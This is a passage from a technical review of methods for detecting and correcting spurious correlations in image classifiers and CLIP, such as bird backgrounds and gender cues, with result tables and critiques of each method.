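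### Tests of the concepts and the flags

Choi and colleagues first checked whether single SAE units can detect a concept in an image. On six data sets with labels for objects, textures, backgrounds, faces, emotions and actions, the units had an average F1 score of 0.72. Two captioning models, LLaVA-NeXT and BLIP-2, scored 0.58 and 0.43. Their captions were often too general, for example describing blond hair as "light-colored". The comparison favors the SAE, though, because Choi and colleagues used labeled images to pick the best unit for each concept, while the captioning models weren't given the concepts to look for.

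ConceptScope tests its flags on data with known biases. In one version of NICO++, for example, 95% of the training images of mammals show rocks, and five other classes each have their own background. ConceptScope flags the bias concepts of each class and then retrieves the ten test images from another class that activate them most. The score is the share of these images that show the first class's background. ConceptScope scored 74%. The best of three earlier methods, which look for patterns in a trained classifier's mistakes, was ViG-Bias at 65%. On Waterbirds and CelebA, ConceptScope and two of the earlier methods all scored 100%. The test measures whether a method finds a known bias, but flagging harmless concepts as well doesn't lower the score, so it provides little information about false alarms.

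ConceptScope found biases that nobody had labeled before, including associations of bridegrooms with East Asian settings, ice rinks with New York City, necklaces with mannequins, and burgers with french fries.

Choi and colleagues then used the concepts to sort ImageNet's test images into four groups, depending on whether the target and bias concepts were stronger or weaker than the average in the class's training images. They measured the accuracy of 34 networks, which consistently fell in this order:

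1. strong target, strong bias;
2. strong target, weak bias;
3. weak target, strong bias;
4. weak target, weak bias.

The same order appeared on a test set of sketches. So the networks did worse when the usual context was missing, and worse still when the target concept was weak. This fits with the networks relying on context but doesn't prove it, because images without the usual context may be harder for other reasons, such as an odd camera angle. Comparing the same turtle picture with and without the beach would be a more direct test.

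### Filling the gaps in a concept graph

A measure of the data can also determine how to correct it. S²COPE drops skin lesion images that show patches, and ConBias adds images for combinations that are rare. Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Data Diagnosis and Debiasing with Concept Graphs*, start with a list of the concepts in each image. They build a graph that connects two concepts, or a concept and a class, if they appear in the same image. Then they look for *cliques*, sets of concepts that are all connected to each other, and keep those that occur with every class. If $n_i(K)$ images of class $i$ contain all the concepts in clique $K$, ConBias requests

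$$\hat n_i(K) = \max_j n_j(K) - n_i(K)$$

new images of class $i$ with these concepts.

ConBias starts with the largest cliques and updates the counts as it goes. Suppose 300 waterbirds and 20 landbirds appear with both beach and ocean, and 500 waterbirds and 60 landbirds appear with ocean in total. ConBias first adds 280 landbirds with beach and ocean. This raises the number of landbirds with ocean to 340, so only 160 more are needed to match the waterbirds. In the opposite order, it would add 440 landbirds with ocean and then 280 with both, leaving 780 landbirds with ocean against 500 waterbirds.

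For each request, Stable Diffusion generates a scene, CLIP checks that the scene shows the requested concepts, and the program pastes in a bird cut from a training image. The table compares this with two other ways to add variety. RandAug applies random changes to the training images, and ALIA uses a language model to generate ideas for new scenes. "Misleading" test images are those in which the spurious concepts don't match the class. In COCO-GB, the classes are men and women, and the concepts are everyday objects such as motorcycles.

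| Method | Waterbirds, balanced | Waterbirds, misleading | UrbanCars, balanced | UrbanCars, misleading | COCO-GB, balanced | COCO-GB, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 67.1% | 44.9% | 73.5% | 40.5% | 58.5% | 51.9% |
| RandAug | 73.7% | 60.2% | 76.3% | 46.1% | 55.8% | 50.2% |
| ALIA | 69.6% | 48.2% | 74.0% | 42.5% | 58.7% | 52.4% |
| ConBias | 77.9% | 69.3% | 78.3% | 52.9% | 58.8% | 51.4% |

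ConBias at first brought no clear gain on COCO-GB, where Chakraborty and colleagues had added only 260 images. Accuracy improved as they added more images, up to about 1,000.

Both the choice of concepts and pasting in birds contribute to the result on Waterbirds. With the image editor that ALIA uses, ConBias reached 60.5% on misleading backgrounds, 12 points above ALIA but 9 points below its own result with pasted birds. Some of the gain may also come from balancing the classes. ConBias compares counts instead of shares, so filling every gap would even out the numbers of landbirds and waterbirds. This can't explain the gain on UrbanCars, where the classes are the same size.

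The networks in these experiments were weak to begin with. ConBias's 69.3% is an average over both groups with misleading backgrounds, and Kirichenko and colleagues' ResNet-50, with standard training alone, scored higher than that even in its worst group.

On UrbanCars, Chakraborty and colleagues also measured the three accuracy gaps:

| Added images | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap |
|---|---|---|---|
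| None | −11.2 | −21.5 | −54.8 |
| For backgrounds only | −5.0 | −19.4 | −38.0 |
| For objects only | −6.3 | −19.2 | −47.3 |
| For each separately | −5.6 | −23.2 | −47.6 |
| ConBias, with combinations | −6.0 | −18.4 | −41.4 |

The paper describes ConBias's joint gap as the smallest, but adding images for backgrounds alone produced a smaller one. The backgrounds-only method also didn't widen the object gap, unlike the corrections that Li and colleagues tried. This is probably because a generated scene replaces everything around the car, including the fire hydrant or cow next to it, so every new image weakens both associations.

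Unlike ConceptScope, ConBias does not separate core features from context. Its concept list for Waterbirds, which comes from captions, includes "duck", "pelican" and "beak". If a few captions of landbird images mention a duck, ConBias will call for many more images of landbirds with ducks in the background.

### Finding biases in captions

Zhang, Fryer and colleagues (2025), in *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks*, leave this decision to a person. Their method, common-sense bias discovery, extracts phrases such as "a big smile" from image captions and clusters those with similar meanings. Each cluster is a concept, and an image has the concept if its caption contains one of the phrases. For every pair of concepts, the method then computes the correlation coefficient

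$$\phi = \frac{x_{11}x_{00} - x_{10}x_{01}}{\sqrt{x_{1*}\,x_{0*}\,x_{*1}\,x_{*0}}},$$

where $x_{11}$ is the number of images with both concepts, $x_{10}$ the number with only the first, and so on, and a star means that the count includes both cases. Someone looks through the pairs with the highest correlations and decides which are spurious. "Teeth" and "smile" can stay, while "cat" and "couch" need correcting.

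The correction changes how often training uses each image so that the spurious concept is equally common in images with and without the target. Suppose 60 of 100 cat pictures and 10 of 100 other pictures show a couch, so $\phi = 0.52$. If each couch picture without a cat counts six times and each remaining picture without a cat counts 0.44 times, couches make up 60% of both classes and $\phi$ is zero. Because $\phi$ compares images with and without the target, it flags nothing in balanced data except by chance.

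Zhang and colleagues tested the correction on CelebA and COCO. These are some of the accuracies in the worst group:

| Target and spurious concept | Standard training | Best of four other methods | Common-sense bias discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV, chair | 72.6% | 82.1% | 84.2% |
| Cat, couch | 84.9% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Umbrella, person | 76.1% | 77.7% | 81.4% |
| Kite, person | 93.7% | 94.1% | 94.5% |
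| Receding hairline, gray hair | 18.6% | 35.1% | 33.7% |

The method had the best result on all the COCO tasks, but it had an advantage because it corrected exactly the pair of concepts that the test measured, while the four other methods had to infer the bias.

Captions are an imperfect record of what an image contains, because people mention what they notice. Across 20 concepts, whether a caption mentioned a concept correlated at only 0.55 with whether the label listed it. The correlations between concepts computed from captions were more reliable, agreeing with those computed from labels at 0.78. The method cannot detect a concept that captions never mention, such as a faint watermark.

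### Whether bias in the data predicts bias in the model

Correcting the data before training makes sense only if the classifier would otherwise learn the bias. Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs*, compare the two directly with a tool called BAGEL. For each class $y$ and concept $c$, it computes

$$p_{\text{data}}(c \mid y) = \frac{N_{y,c}}{N_y}, \qquad p_{\text{model}}(c \mid y) = \frac{1}{N_y}\sum_{x \in y} g_c\big(a(x)\big).$$

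The first number is the share of the class's images that show the concept. For the second, a logistic regression $g_c$ estimates the probability that the concept is present from a layer's activations $a(x)$. BAGEL draws a green line between class and concept if both numbers are at least 0.5. The line is blue if only the number from the data is that high, and red if only the number from the model is.

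For a ResNet50 that separates red foxes from kit foxes, the concept "grassland" was blue and "forest" was red. For a DenseNet121 that separates huskies from wolves, "forest", "mountain" and "wood" were red. Chorna and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned associations of their own.

A simpler explanation for the red lines is that the logistic regressions give extra weight to rare cases, so that images with and without the concept count equally. Suppose forests appear in 10% of the images and the activations contain no information about them. The regression then outputs 0.5 for every image, which meets the threshold, so BAGEL reports a bias that exists only in the model.

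The green lines also don't show that the network relies on a concept. If a regression detects the concept accurately, $p_{\text{model}}$ will be close to $p_{\text{data}}$ whether or not the network uses the concept for its answer. Chorna and colleagues caution that detecting a concept in a network doesn't prove that the concept affects the decision. Their numerical test has the same limit, because it measures what share of the five strongest biases in the data each method also finds in the network. On huskies and wolves, one version of BAGEL found 88% and TCAV 60%, but on cats and dogs BAGEL found 80% and TCAV 90%.

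### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022), an older study of ImageNet, tested reliance more directly, using photographs that show a suspected concept without the class. It calls a spurious feature *harmful* if that feature alone is enough to make a classifier predict the class.

They began with a ResNet50 trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to an image. For each class, they multiplied every activation in the last layer before the class scores by its weight for that class. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these products vary most among the class's training images. This splits the class score into contributions from separate components:

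$$f_k(x) = \text{constant} + \sum_l \alpha_l(x)$$

One component of "hummingbird", for example, responds to bird feeders. To see what a component represents, Neuhaus and colleagues gradually changed a gray image to increase $\alpha_l$, until a feeder appeared but no hummingbird. One person inspected ten components for each of the 1,000 classes, which took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 harmful features in 233 classes remained.

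To confirm these spurious features, the researchers searched a collection of nine million photographs for images that contained the feature but not the object. Four networks, including three ordinary ones, labeled feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. They even labeled bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. For each of these features, all four networks misclassified between 77 and 179 of the 625 top-ranked images.

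Graffiti is also one of the frequent context concepts that ConceptScope lists for freight cars, so this model bias could have been predicted from the data. Feeders would have been harder to predict, because they are clearly visible in only 15% of the hummingbird training images and partly visible in another 15%. BAGEL's 50% threshold would miss them, and ConceptScope's might too.

The feeder is such a strong cue because it appears only with hummingbirds in the training set. A measure of concept bias therefore has to account for how often a concept appears in other classes, as $\phi$ does. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class. A feeder in 15% of the hummingbird images and nowhere else has a $\phi$ of 0.39. A beach in 75% of the turtle images has a $\phi$ of only 0.18 if beaches also appear in 20,000 images of other classes. In COCO, people appear in 92.4% of the kite pictures,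 but they are common in other pictures too, so $\phi$ is 0.10. The kite classifier was only about three points less accurate on pictures without a person.

These are a few examples, and nobody has checked across all of ImageNet how well $\phi$ predicts which features are harmful. A network also may not use a concept that has a high $\phi$, as Kim and colleagues found in their experiment with cabs and printed words.

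### Subtracting the feeder from the score

Neuhaus and colleagues' correction, SpuFix, needs no retraining. It subtracts the contribution of each harmful component from the score of its class whenever the contribution is positive:

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\big(\alpha_l(x),\, 0\big)$$

Here $S_k$ is the set of harmful components of class $k$. Suppose an image of a bee on a feeder gets a score of 12 for "hummingbird" and 10 for "bee", and the feeder contributes 3 to the hummingbird score. SpuFix removes that contribution, which lowers the hummingbird score to 9, so the classifier predicts "bee". P-ClArC would remove the feeder from the activations and therefore from the scores of all classes. SpuFix changes only the hummingbird score, so the feeder can still contribute to the scores of other classes for which it might be informative.

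To apply SpuFix to another network, the researchers look for the direction in its weighted activations that varies most closely with $\alpha_l$ over the class's training images. They measured the effect on Spurious ImageNet, a test set with 75 images for each of 100 harmful features. The score is the AUROC for telling images of the class from images of the feature alone, averaged over the 100 classes:

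| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 used to find the features | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, fine-tuned | 88.2% | 88.2% | 0.912 | 0.914 |

The images in this test set are unusually hard, because Neuhaus and colleagues kept only those that at least two of four networks had misclassified. SpuFix improved every network in the table, but the gain was large only for the one in which they had found the components. For ConvNeXt-L, pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many more classes, raised the AUROC by 0.107, compared with 0.016 for SpuFix. Bird feeders and eucalyptus are separate classes in that collection, so pretraining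 penalized the network for confusing a feeder with a hummingbird.

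## Deleting concepts named in words from CLIP and concept bottleneck models

To find the bird feeder in the hummingbird score, a person had to look at pictures for each component. With CLIP, one can type the concept's name instead, as CUBIC does. CLIP has an image network and a text network, which turn a picture and its caption into similar vectors, called *embeddings*, so nobody has to collect example pictures of the concept.

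### How the background sways CLIP

CLIP can classify images without any training on the classes, which researchers call *zero-shot* classification. Someone writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and CLIP compares the embedding $v_x$ of an image with the embedding $t_c$ of each class's sentence:

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(v_x, t_c)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{c'} \exp\big(\cos(v_x, t_{c'})/\tau\big)}$$

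The constant $\tau$ determines how much small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. With $\tau = 0.01$, similarities of 0.26 to "landbird" and 0.25 to "waterbird" give "landbird" a probability of 73%.

The background can easily cause a difference of this size. Suppose the embedding of a picture is roughly the sum of a part for the bird and a part for the scene. If the gull part adds 0.02 to the similarity with "waterbird" minus the similarity with "landbird", and the forest part subtracts 0.03, CLIP will classify a gull in a forest as a landbird.

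*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* tested whether embeddings add up like this. It pasted random objects onto random scenes 300,000 times and compared each collage's embedding with the sum of the object's and the scene's embeddings. With networks of about the same size, the average cosine similarity was 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for the newer SigLIP 2, which both learned from captions, and 0.66 for DINOv2, which learned from images alone.

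These scores are weaker evidence than they seem. If the scene had no effect on the collage's embedding, the similarity would still be $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$, where $c$ is the cosine similarity between the object's and the scene's separate embeddings. For $c = 0.5$, this is 0.87. The paper notes that CLIP's image embeddings lie in a narrow cone, so part of the difference between the models may come from how close together each model's embeddings are in general.

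Zero-shot CLIP never trained on the biased Waterbirds images, yet its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranges from 31.9% to 51.3% in the papers below. Two papers report 47.9% and 31.9% for the same kind of network trained on the same web collection, probably because they used different sentences to describe the classes. Each correction is therefore best compared with the baseline from its own paper.

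### Rebuilding the embedding from 50 concepts

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, split embeddings into concepts and then put them back together without the spurious ones. They write the embeddings of all images as a table $A$ with one row per image, rescale it, and approximate it as

$$A \approx Z\,Y^\top.$$

The 50 columns of $Y$ are perpendicular directions that represent concepts, and each row of $Z$ lists how strongly one image shows each concept. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the 50 directions that capture the most variation. But any rotation of these directions fits the data equally well, and the ones SVD returns tend to mix unrelated things, such as furniture and animals.

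Zhao and colleagues choose a better rotation with *Varimax*, an old statistical method that looks for directions along which most images have values near zero and a few have large ones. For example, if two images have the values $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ along two directions, rotating the directions by 45 degrees changes these values to $(1.41, 0)$ and $(0, 1.41)$, so each image now shows only one concept.

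To find the spurious concepts in Waterbirds, they write descriptions that combine a kind of bird with a kind of background and look up which ones match each concept best. If the best matches share a background but name different birds, the concept counts as spurious. They set its values in $Z$ to zero, rebuild the embeddings and classify them with the usual sentences. Here are the accuracies with a small CLIP network:

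| Embedding | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.8% | 38.1% | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| Rebuilt from all 50 concepts | 85.5% | 39.0% | 78.1% | 74.9% |
| Rebuilt without spurious concepts | 89.6% | 60.7% | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 22.6 points. Rebuilding the embeddings accounts for only 0.9 points, so nearly all of the gain comes from leaving out the background concepts. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA hardly changed. The spurious concept there was eyeglasses, not gender, and the original CLIP had a gap of only seven points.

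Zhao and colleagues prove that Varimax finds the true concepts if, among other conditions, the concepts' strengths vary independently from image to image. A spurious correlation violates this condition. They list 4,795 images for Waterbirds, the size of its biased training set. If they computed the concepts from those images, some may combine waterbirds with water, and deleting those would also remove information about the bird.

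They also test whether embeddings have preferred directions by comparing them with copies in which every image's values are rotated at random. Embeddings of ImageNet photographs differed clearly from such copies, while embeddings of random noise did not. This shows that the photograph embeddings have some structure, but not that each of the 50 concepts is real.

### A language model rates the weights

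The method SITH makes its correction in CLIP's weights, so it doesn't have to process each new embedding. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, apply it to a vision transformer. In each layer, several *attention heads* copy information from the image's patches into a vector that eventually becomes the image's embedding. Each head has one set of weights that determines which patches it copies from and another, the matrix $W$, that determines what it copies. SVD splits $W$ into a sum:

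$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

For a patch with activation $x$, the head computes $x \cdot u_i$, multiplies it by the strength $\sigma_i$ and adds the result to the output in the direction of the *singular vector* $v_i$. Setting $\sigma_i$ to zero stops the head from adding anything in that direction.

To find out what a singular vector stands for, Gentile and colleagues approximate it by a weighted sum of five phrases from ConceptNet, a large collection of everyday concepts. They pick the phrases one at a time. After the first, each new phrase $\gamma$ is the one with the highest score

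$$r \cdot \gamma + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{\gamma' \in S} \gamma \cdot \gamma',$$

where $r$ is the part of the vector that the chosen phrases $S$ don't yet explain. The second term favors phrases that are similar to the ones already chosen, which makes the list easier to understand. For one vector, the result was "ocean beach", "surf culture", "sandiego", "catalina island" and "southern california".

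The last four layers of the network have 4,096 singular vectors, too many for a person to check. Gentile and colleagues therefore give each vector's list of phrases to a language model, GPT-5-mini, and ask it to rate how closely the list relates to backgrounds or locations, from 1 ("not related at all") to 5 ("strongly related"). If the rating is 3 or more, they set the vector's strength to zero.

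| Correction on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random vectors removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| TextSpan, which removes whole heads | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| SITH | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The random control shows that the choice of vectors matters. The advantage over the older TextSpan is only 2.6 points, so switching off whole heads that deal with places already gave most of the gain.

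The language model has no access to the images or the classifier's mistakes. Its rating indicates whether the phrases describe a background, but not whether the vector affects how the classifier distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds. This is enough for Waterbirds, where the background never defines the class. In a task that included ice rinks or beaches as classes, using the same rating would remove core features. The paper also calls the method data-free. The SVD needs no data, but finding the phrases requires the average embedding of a collection of web images, because CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in different regions.

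### Training the network to ignore backgrounds

The method in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, background-invariant anchor pre-training (BAP), uses cut-out objects instead of names. For each object, it:

1. pastes the cut-out onto many random scenes and computes the embeddings with the original network;
2. averages these embeddings to get the object's *anchor*;
3. pastes the cut-out onto new scenes and trains the network to give each of these collages an embedding close to the anchor.

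If embeddings are sums, the anchor for an object with part $v_{\text{obj}}$ on $K$ scenes is, up to its length,

$$a \approx v_{\text{obj}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_{\text{scene}}^{(k)}.$$

The second term approaches the average over all scenes, which is the same for every object, so it doesn't help distinguish them. Its variance around that average is proportional to $1/K$.

After this training, the network stays fixed, and one can use it for zero-shot classification or train a linear classifier on its embeddings. The table shows CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. For the last two columns, the background matched the bird in 95% or 100% of the linear classifier's training images.

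| Network | Zero-shot | Linear classifier, 95% | Linear classifier, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 51.3% | 61.6% | 24.5% |
| Trained on the same collages with class labels | not listed | 82.7% | 71.4% |
| BAP | 72.1% | 92.1% | 91.8% |

The paper describes the last result as the first above 90% without any images from the small groups. The linear classifier trained on no such images, but the network had already processed many waterbirds on land, because the collages for BAP combine birds and scenes from the same two collections as Waterbirds. The second row shows how much such collages help on their own.

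A more convincing test used real photographs of vehicles. For example, all the training cars were on grass and all the trucks on water. BAP raised worst-group accuracy by 30 points over the original CLIP, although BAP's collages contained no trucks. So the network seems to have learned to ignore backgrounds for vehicles in general.

BAP's success doesn't depend much on whether embeddings are exact sums. Another experiment used two random directions as anchors, one for waterbirds and one for landbirds. Worst-group accuracy on bird collages was still 90.2%, so mapping many backgrounds to one target is enough to suppress them. But on real photographs, accuracy fell to 11.7%, so the averaged anchors are necessary to preserve what CLIP has already learned about birds.

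BAP needs relatively few cut-outs. With 50 objects, each placed on enough scenes, accuracy was within three points of that with about 5,000 objects. Using rough rectangles instead of exact outlines still gave 82.5% accuracy. However, BAP makes the network worse at recognizing backgrounds, and it can't help with a concept that is part of the object, like gender in CelebA.

### What other corrections need to know in advance

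DIAL starts from the names of the spurious concepts. Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, rewrite the embeddings with a sparse autoencoder, as ConceptScope does, and look for the units that belong to a name such as "male". They first let CLIP itself divide the images into those with and without the attribute $a$. Each unit $j$ then gets the score

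$$S(j, a) = \big(\bar z_j^{\text{with}} - \bar z_j^{\text{without}}\big)\cdot \cos(f_j, t_a),$$

where $\bar z_j$ is the unit's average activation in each set, $f_j$ its direction and $t_a$ the embedding of the name. A high score means that the unit is more active in images with the attribute and also points toward its name. DIAL applies projection along the highest-scoring units' directions, but only to images that seem out of place in the class CLIP assigns them to, so it is a conditional correction.

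A variant, DIAL+, needs no names. It looks for units whose removal changes CLIP's answer and keeps the ones that do so most often in the out-of-place images. Worst-group accuracy was as follows:

| Data and network | Zero-shot CLIP | DIAL | DIAL+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, small | 78.9% | 83.5% | 83.4% |
| CelebA, large | 73.4% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Waterbirds, small | 41.4% | 52.8% | 42.3% |
| Waterbirds, large | 31.9% | 68.7% | 69.2% |
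| Skin lesions (a medical version of CLIP) | 42.2% | 68.4% | 65.5% |

Yalavarthi and colleagues suspect that "land background" covers too many different things for a short description to capture, which may partly explain the weak result with the small network. But DIAL+ uses no description and did even worse there, so the autoencoder or the choice of images may also have contributed. Ideal Words, an older method that changes only the text, reached 60.3% with the small network. It averages each class's embedding over sentences with different backgrounds, so the backgrounds cancel out.

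*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a method that needs images divided into a retain set and a forget set. In its best version, a language model suggests cues that often accompany an object, and a detector looks for them in the images. The retain set shows the object without the cue, and the forget set shows the cue without the object. Further training preserves the vision-language model's answers on the retain set and lowers its confidence that the object is present in images from the forget set.

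This raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 44.9% to 79.6%, but ordinary fine-tuning on data derived from Waterbirds for this experiment already reached 77.1%. If the object is a waterbird and the cue is water, the retain set consists of waterbirds on land and the forget set includes landbirds on water. These are the two small groups, so the method uses much the same information as one with group labels. The paper notes that the method may work less well when object and background are hard to separate.

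A third method requires no knowledge of the bias. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) try to adapt CLIP to a new task without destroying what it has learned. After ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, only 19% of the autoencoder units that had been active for an image stayed active. They add one penalty for changes to the embedding that the autoencoder's units cannot express and another for activating units that were inactive before. This raised the share that stayed active to 78%.

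The method averaged 64.6% accuracy on four shifted versions of ImageNet, such as sketches, compared with 59.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. But a simpler penalty on the size of the change to the embedding gave 64.5%. The method also offers no specific protection against a spurious concept that CLIP already represents. In a picture of a duck on a lake, the units for water are active before fine-tuning, so training can increase their influence without triggering the penalty for new units.

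### Concept bottleneck models

A *concept bottleneck model* (CBM) makes the role of each concept explicit. It first computes a score for every concept on a list, such as "black wings" or "cone-shaped bill", and then predicts the class from these scores alone:

$$\hat y = W g(x) + b$$

Here $g(x)$ is the list of concept scores for the image $x$, and each number in $W$ is the weight of one concept for one class. Setting a concept's weights to zero for all classes deletes it. If the list contains only properties of birds, the background should be unable to affect the answer.

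Kim, Wang and Qiu (2024), in *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort*, checked whether this is true. They used 112 concepts that all describe a bird's appearance and trained another classifier to predict the background of Waterbirds images from the concept scores. Its accuracy would be 50% if the scores contained no information about the background.

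| Source of the features | Accuracy of guessing the background |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 90.1% |
| CBM with scores from CLIP | 72.8% |
| CBM trained on yes-or-no labels for each concept | 53.0% |

In the CLIP version, a concept's score is the component of the image's embedding along the embedding of the concept's name. The scores evidently contain a lot of information beyond the concepts they are named for, which is called *information leakage*.

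A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an embedding has one unit for the bird (1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird) and one for water (1 or 0), and the text "webbed feet" has the embedding $(0.8, 0.6)$ because webbed feet often appear near water in captioned pictures. The score and a yes-or-no version of it are then:

| Image | Score for "webbed feet" | Rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 0.8 | yes |
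| Waterbird on water | 1.4 | yes |
| Landbird on land | −0.8 | no |
| Landbird on water | −0.2 | no |

The exact scores contain information about both the bird and the background, and rounding them leaves only the information about the bird. Kim and colleagues give the same two possible causes: associations in CLIP's embeddings, and scores that can take any value.

They therefore build a CBM with yes-or-no labels produced by other models. The language model GPT-3 proposes concepts for each class. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, describes every training image in a sentence, and GPT-3 extracts keywords from the descriptions. They treat any keyword whose correlation with a class is above 0.3 as potentially spurious and drop the proposed concepts that resemble it. On Waterbirds, this removes concepts such as "tree". LLaVA then labels each image for the remaining concepts.

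The threshold of 0.3 is another trigger based only on correlation, so it would also flag a word like "duck". One-sentence descriptions are likely to mention trees and water but not the shape of a bill, which may limit the damage.

LLaVA found 92% of the concepts that people had labeled, but only 21% of its "yes" answers agreed with those labels. A CBM trained on its labels for the 112 bird concepts still had a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, compared with 85.0% for human labels. Kim and colleagues found that LLaVA often confuses an object with its background. For example, it tended to label letter openers as wooden when they were pictured on wooden tables. Such errors can reintroduce background information into a model whose concept list doesn't mention the background, so they added an optional step in which other vision models check the labels.

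### Gender bias that passes through the bottleneck

*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) tested CBMs on about 20,800 photographs of people doing one of 200 activities, such as frying or pedaling. Most of the concepts were objects and places, like "backpack", "piano" and "beach". A bottleneck made of such concepts should hide most of what a picture reveals about a person's gender.

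They measured *bias amplification*, which is how much better one can guess gender from the model's answers than from the true activities with the same amount of random error added. All three models in the comparison use CLIP:

| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 30.7% | 7.12% |
| Classifier on the embedding | 44.1% | 8.68% |
| CBM | 41.5% | 8.19% |

The bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2.6 points and reduced bias amplification by only about 6%. One reason is that the model relies on many more concepts than a person would want to read. For a picture of someone frying food, the most important concepts were "a stove", "a kitchen" and "an oven", but 332 concepts contributed to the prediction. The 307 smallest contributions added up to about as much as the eight largest. Using only the 25 largest, the model predicted "cooking" instead of "frying".

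Tong and colleagues then tried to remove the concepts most closely related to gender. They identified them either by training a model to predict gender from the concepts or by asking a language model to rate the concept names, much as Gentile and colleagues do for backgrounds. Neither approach worked well, because the retrained model conveyed gender through other concepts, like a network trained on UrbanCars that switches from relying on the background to relying on the object. The concepts therefore had to be removed at test time, without retraining afterwards.

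Two other measures helped more. The first keeps only each image's strongest concept scores and sets the rest to zero, so the scores can carry less hidden information. The second is adversarial training, which, unlike the first, requires gender labels. Together they reduced bias by 28% with very little loss of accuracy.

The language model's rating worked for Waterbirds but failed here, probably because the names are less informative. A phrase like "ocean beach" clearly describes a background, whereas a name like "backpack" doesn't indicate gender, even though the concept's score can differ between men and women.

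### What a name leaves behind

Methods that start from names all assume that a name picks out everything the model represents about the concept. The background test by Kim and colleagues is the most direct evidence against this, and SITH provides another example. Gentile and colleagues used SITH to suppress nudity, violence and other unsafe content in CLIP. When they gave the model an unsafe image, the matching safe caption was among its ten best matches 38.9% of the time before the correction and 40.4% after it, compared with 62.3% for Safe-CLIP, a model trained specifically for this purpose. SITH changed only the last four of the network's 24 layers, and the vectors it removed may have carried only part of the information about unsafe content.

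Similarly, Yalavarthi and colleagues found that within a single embedding, setting the units that matched a spurious concept to zero worked much less well than projection along their directions. They suggest that other units with similar directions also carry the concept and that projection weakens these too.

However, much of the remaining error on Waterbirds must come from the sentences for the classes rather than from leftover background. A linear classifier trained on BAP's embeddings got 91.8% in the worst group, even though its training images all showed birds on matching backgrounds. It would have relied on the background if the embeddings still made that easy, so they can't contain much usable information about it. Yet the same network got only 72.1% in zero-shot classification. "Waterbird" may be a poor description of some of the species in the data, and the word itself contains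 "water".

A correction can therefore remove almost all information about the background from the image embeddings and still have a low zero-shot score, so the 60.7% from Zhao and colleagues and the 70.6% from SITH don't measure how much of that information is left. Training a classifier to predict the background from the corrected embeddings, as Kim and colleagues did with concept scores, would measure it directly.
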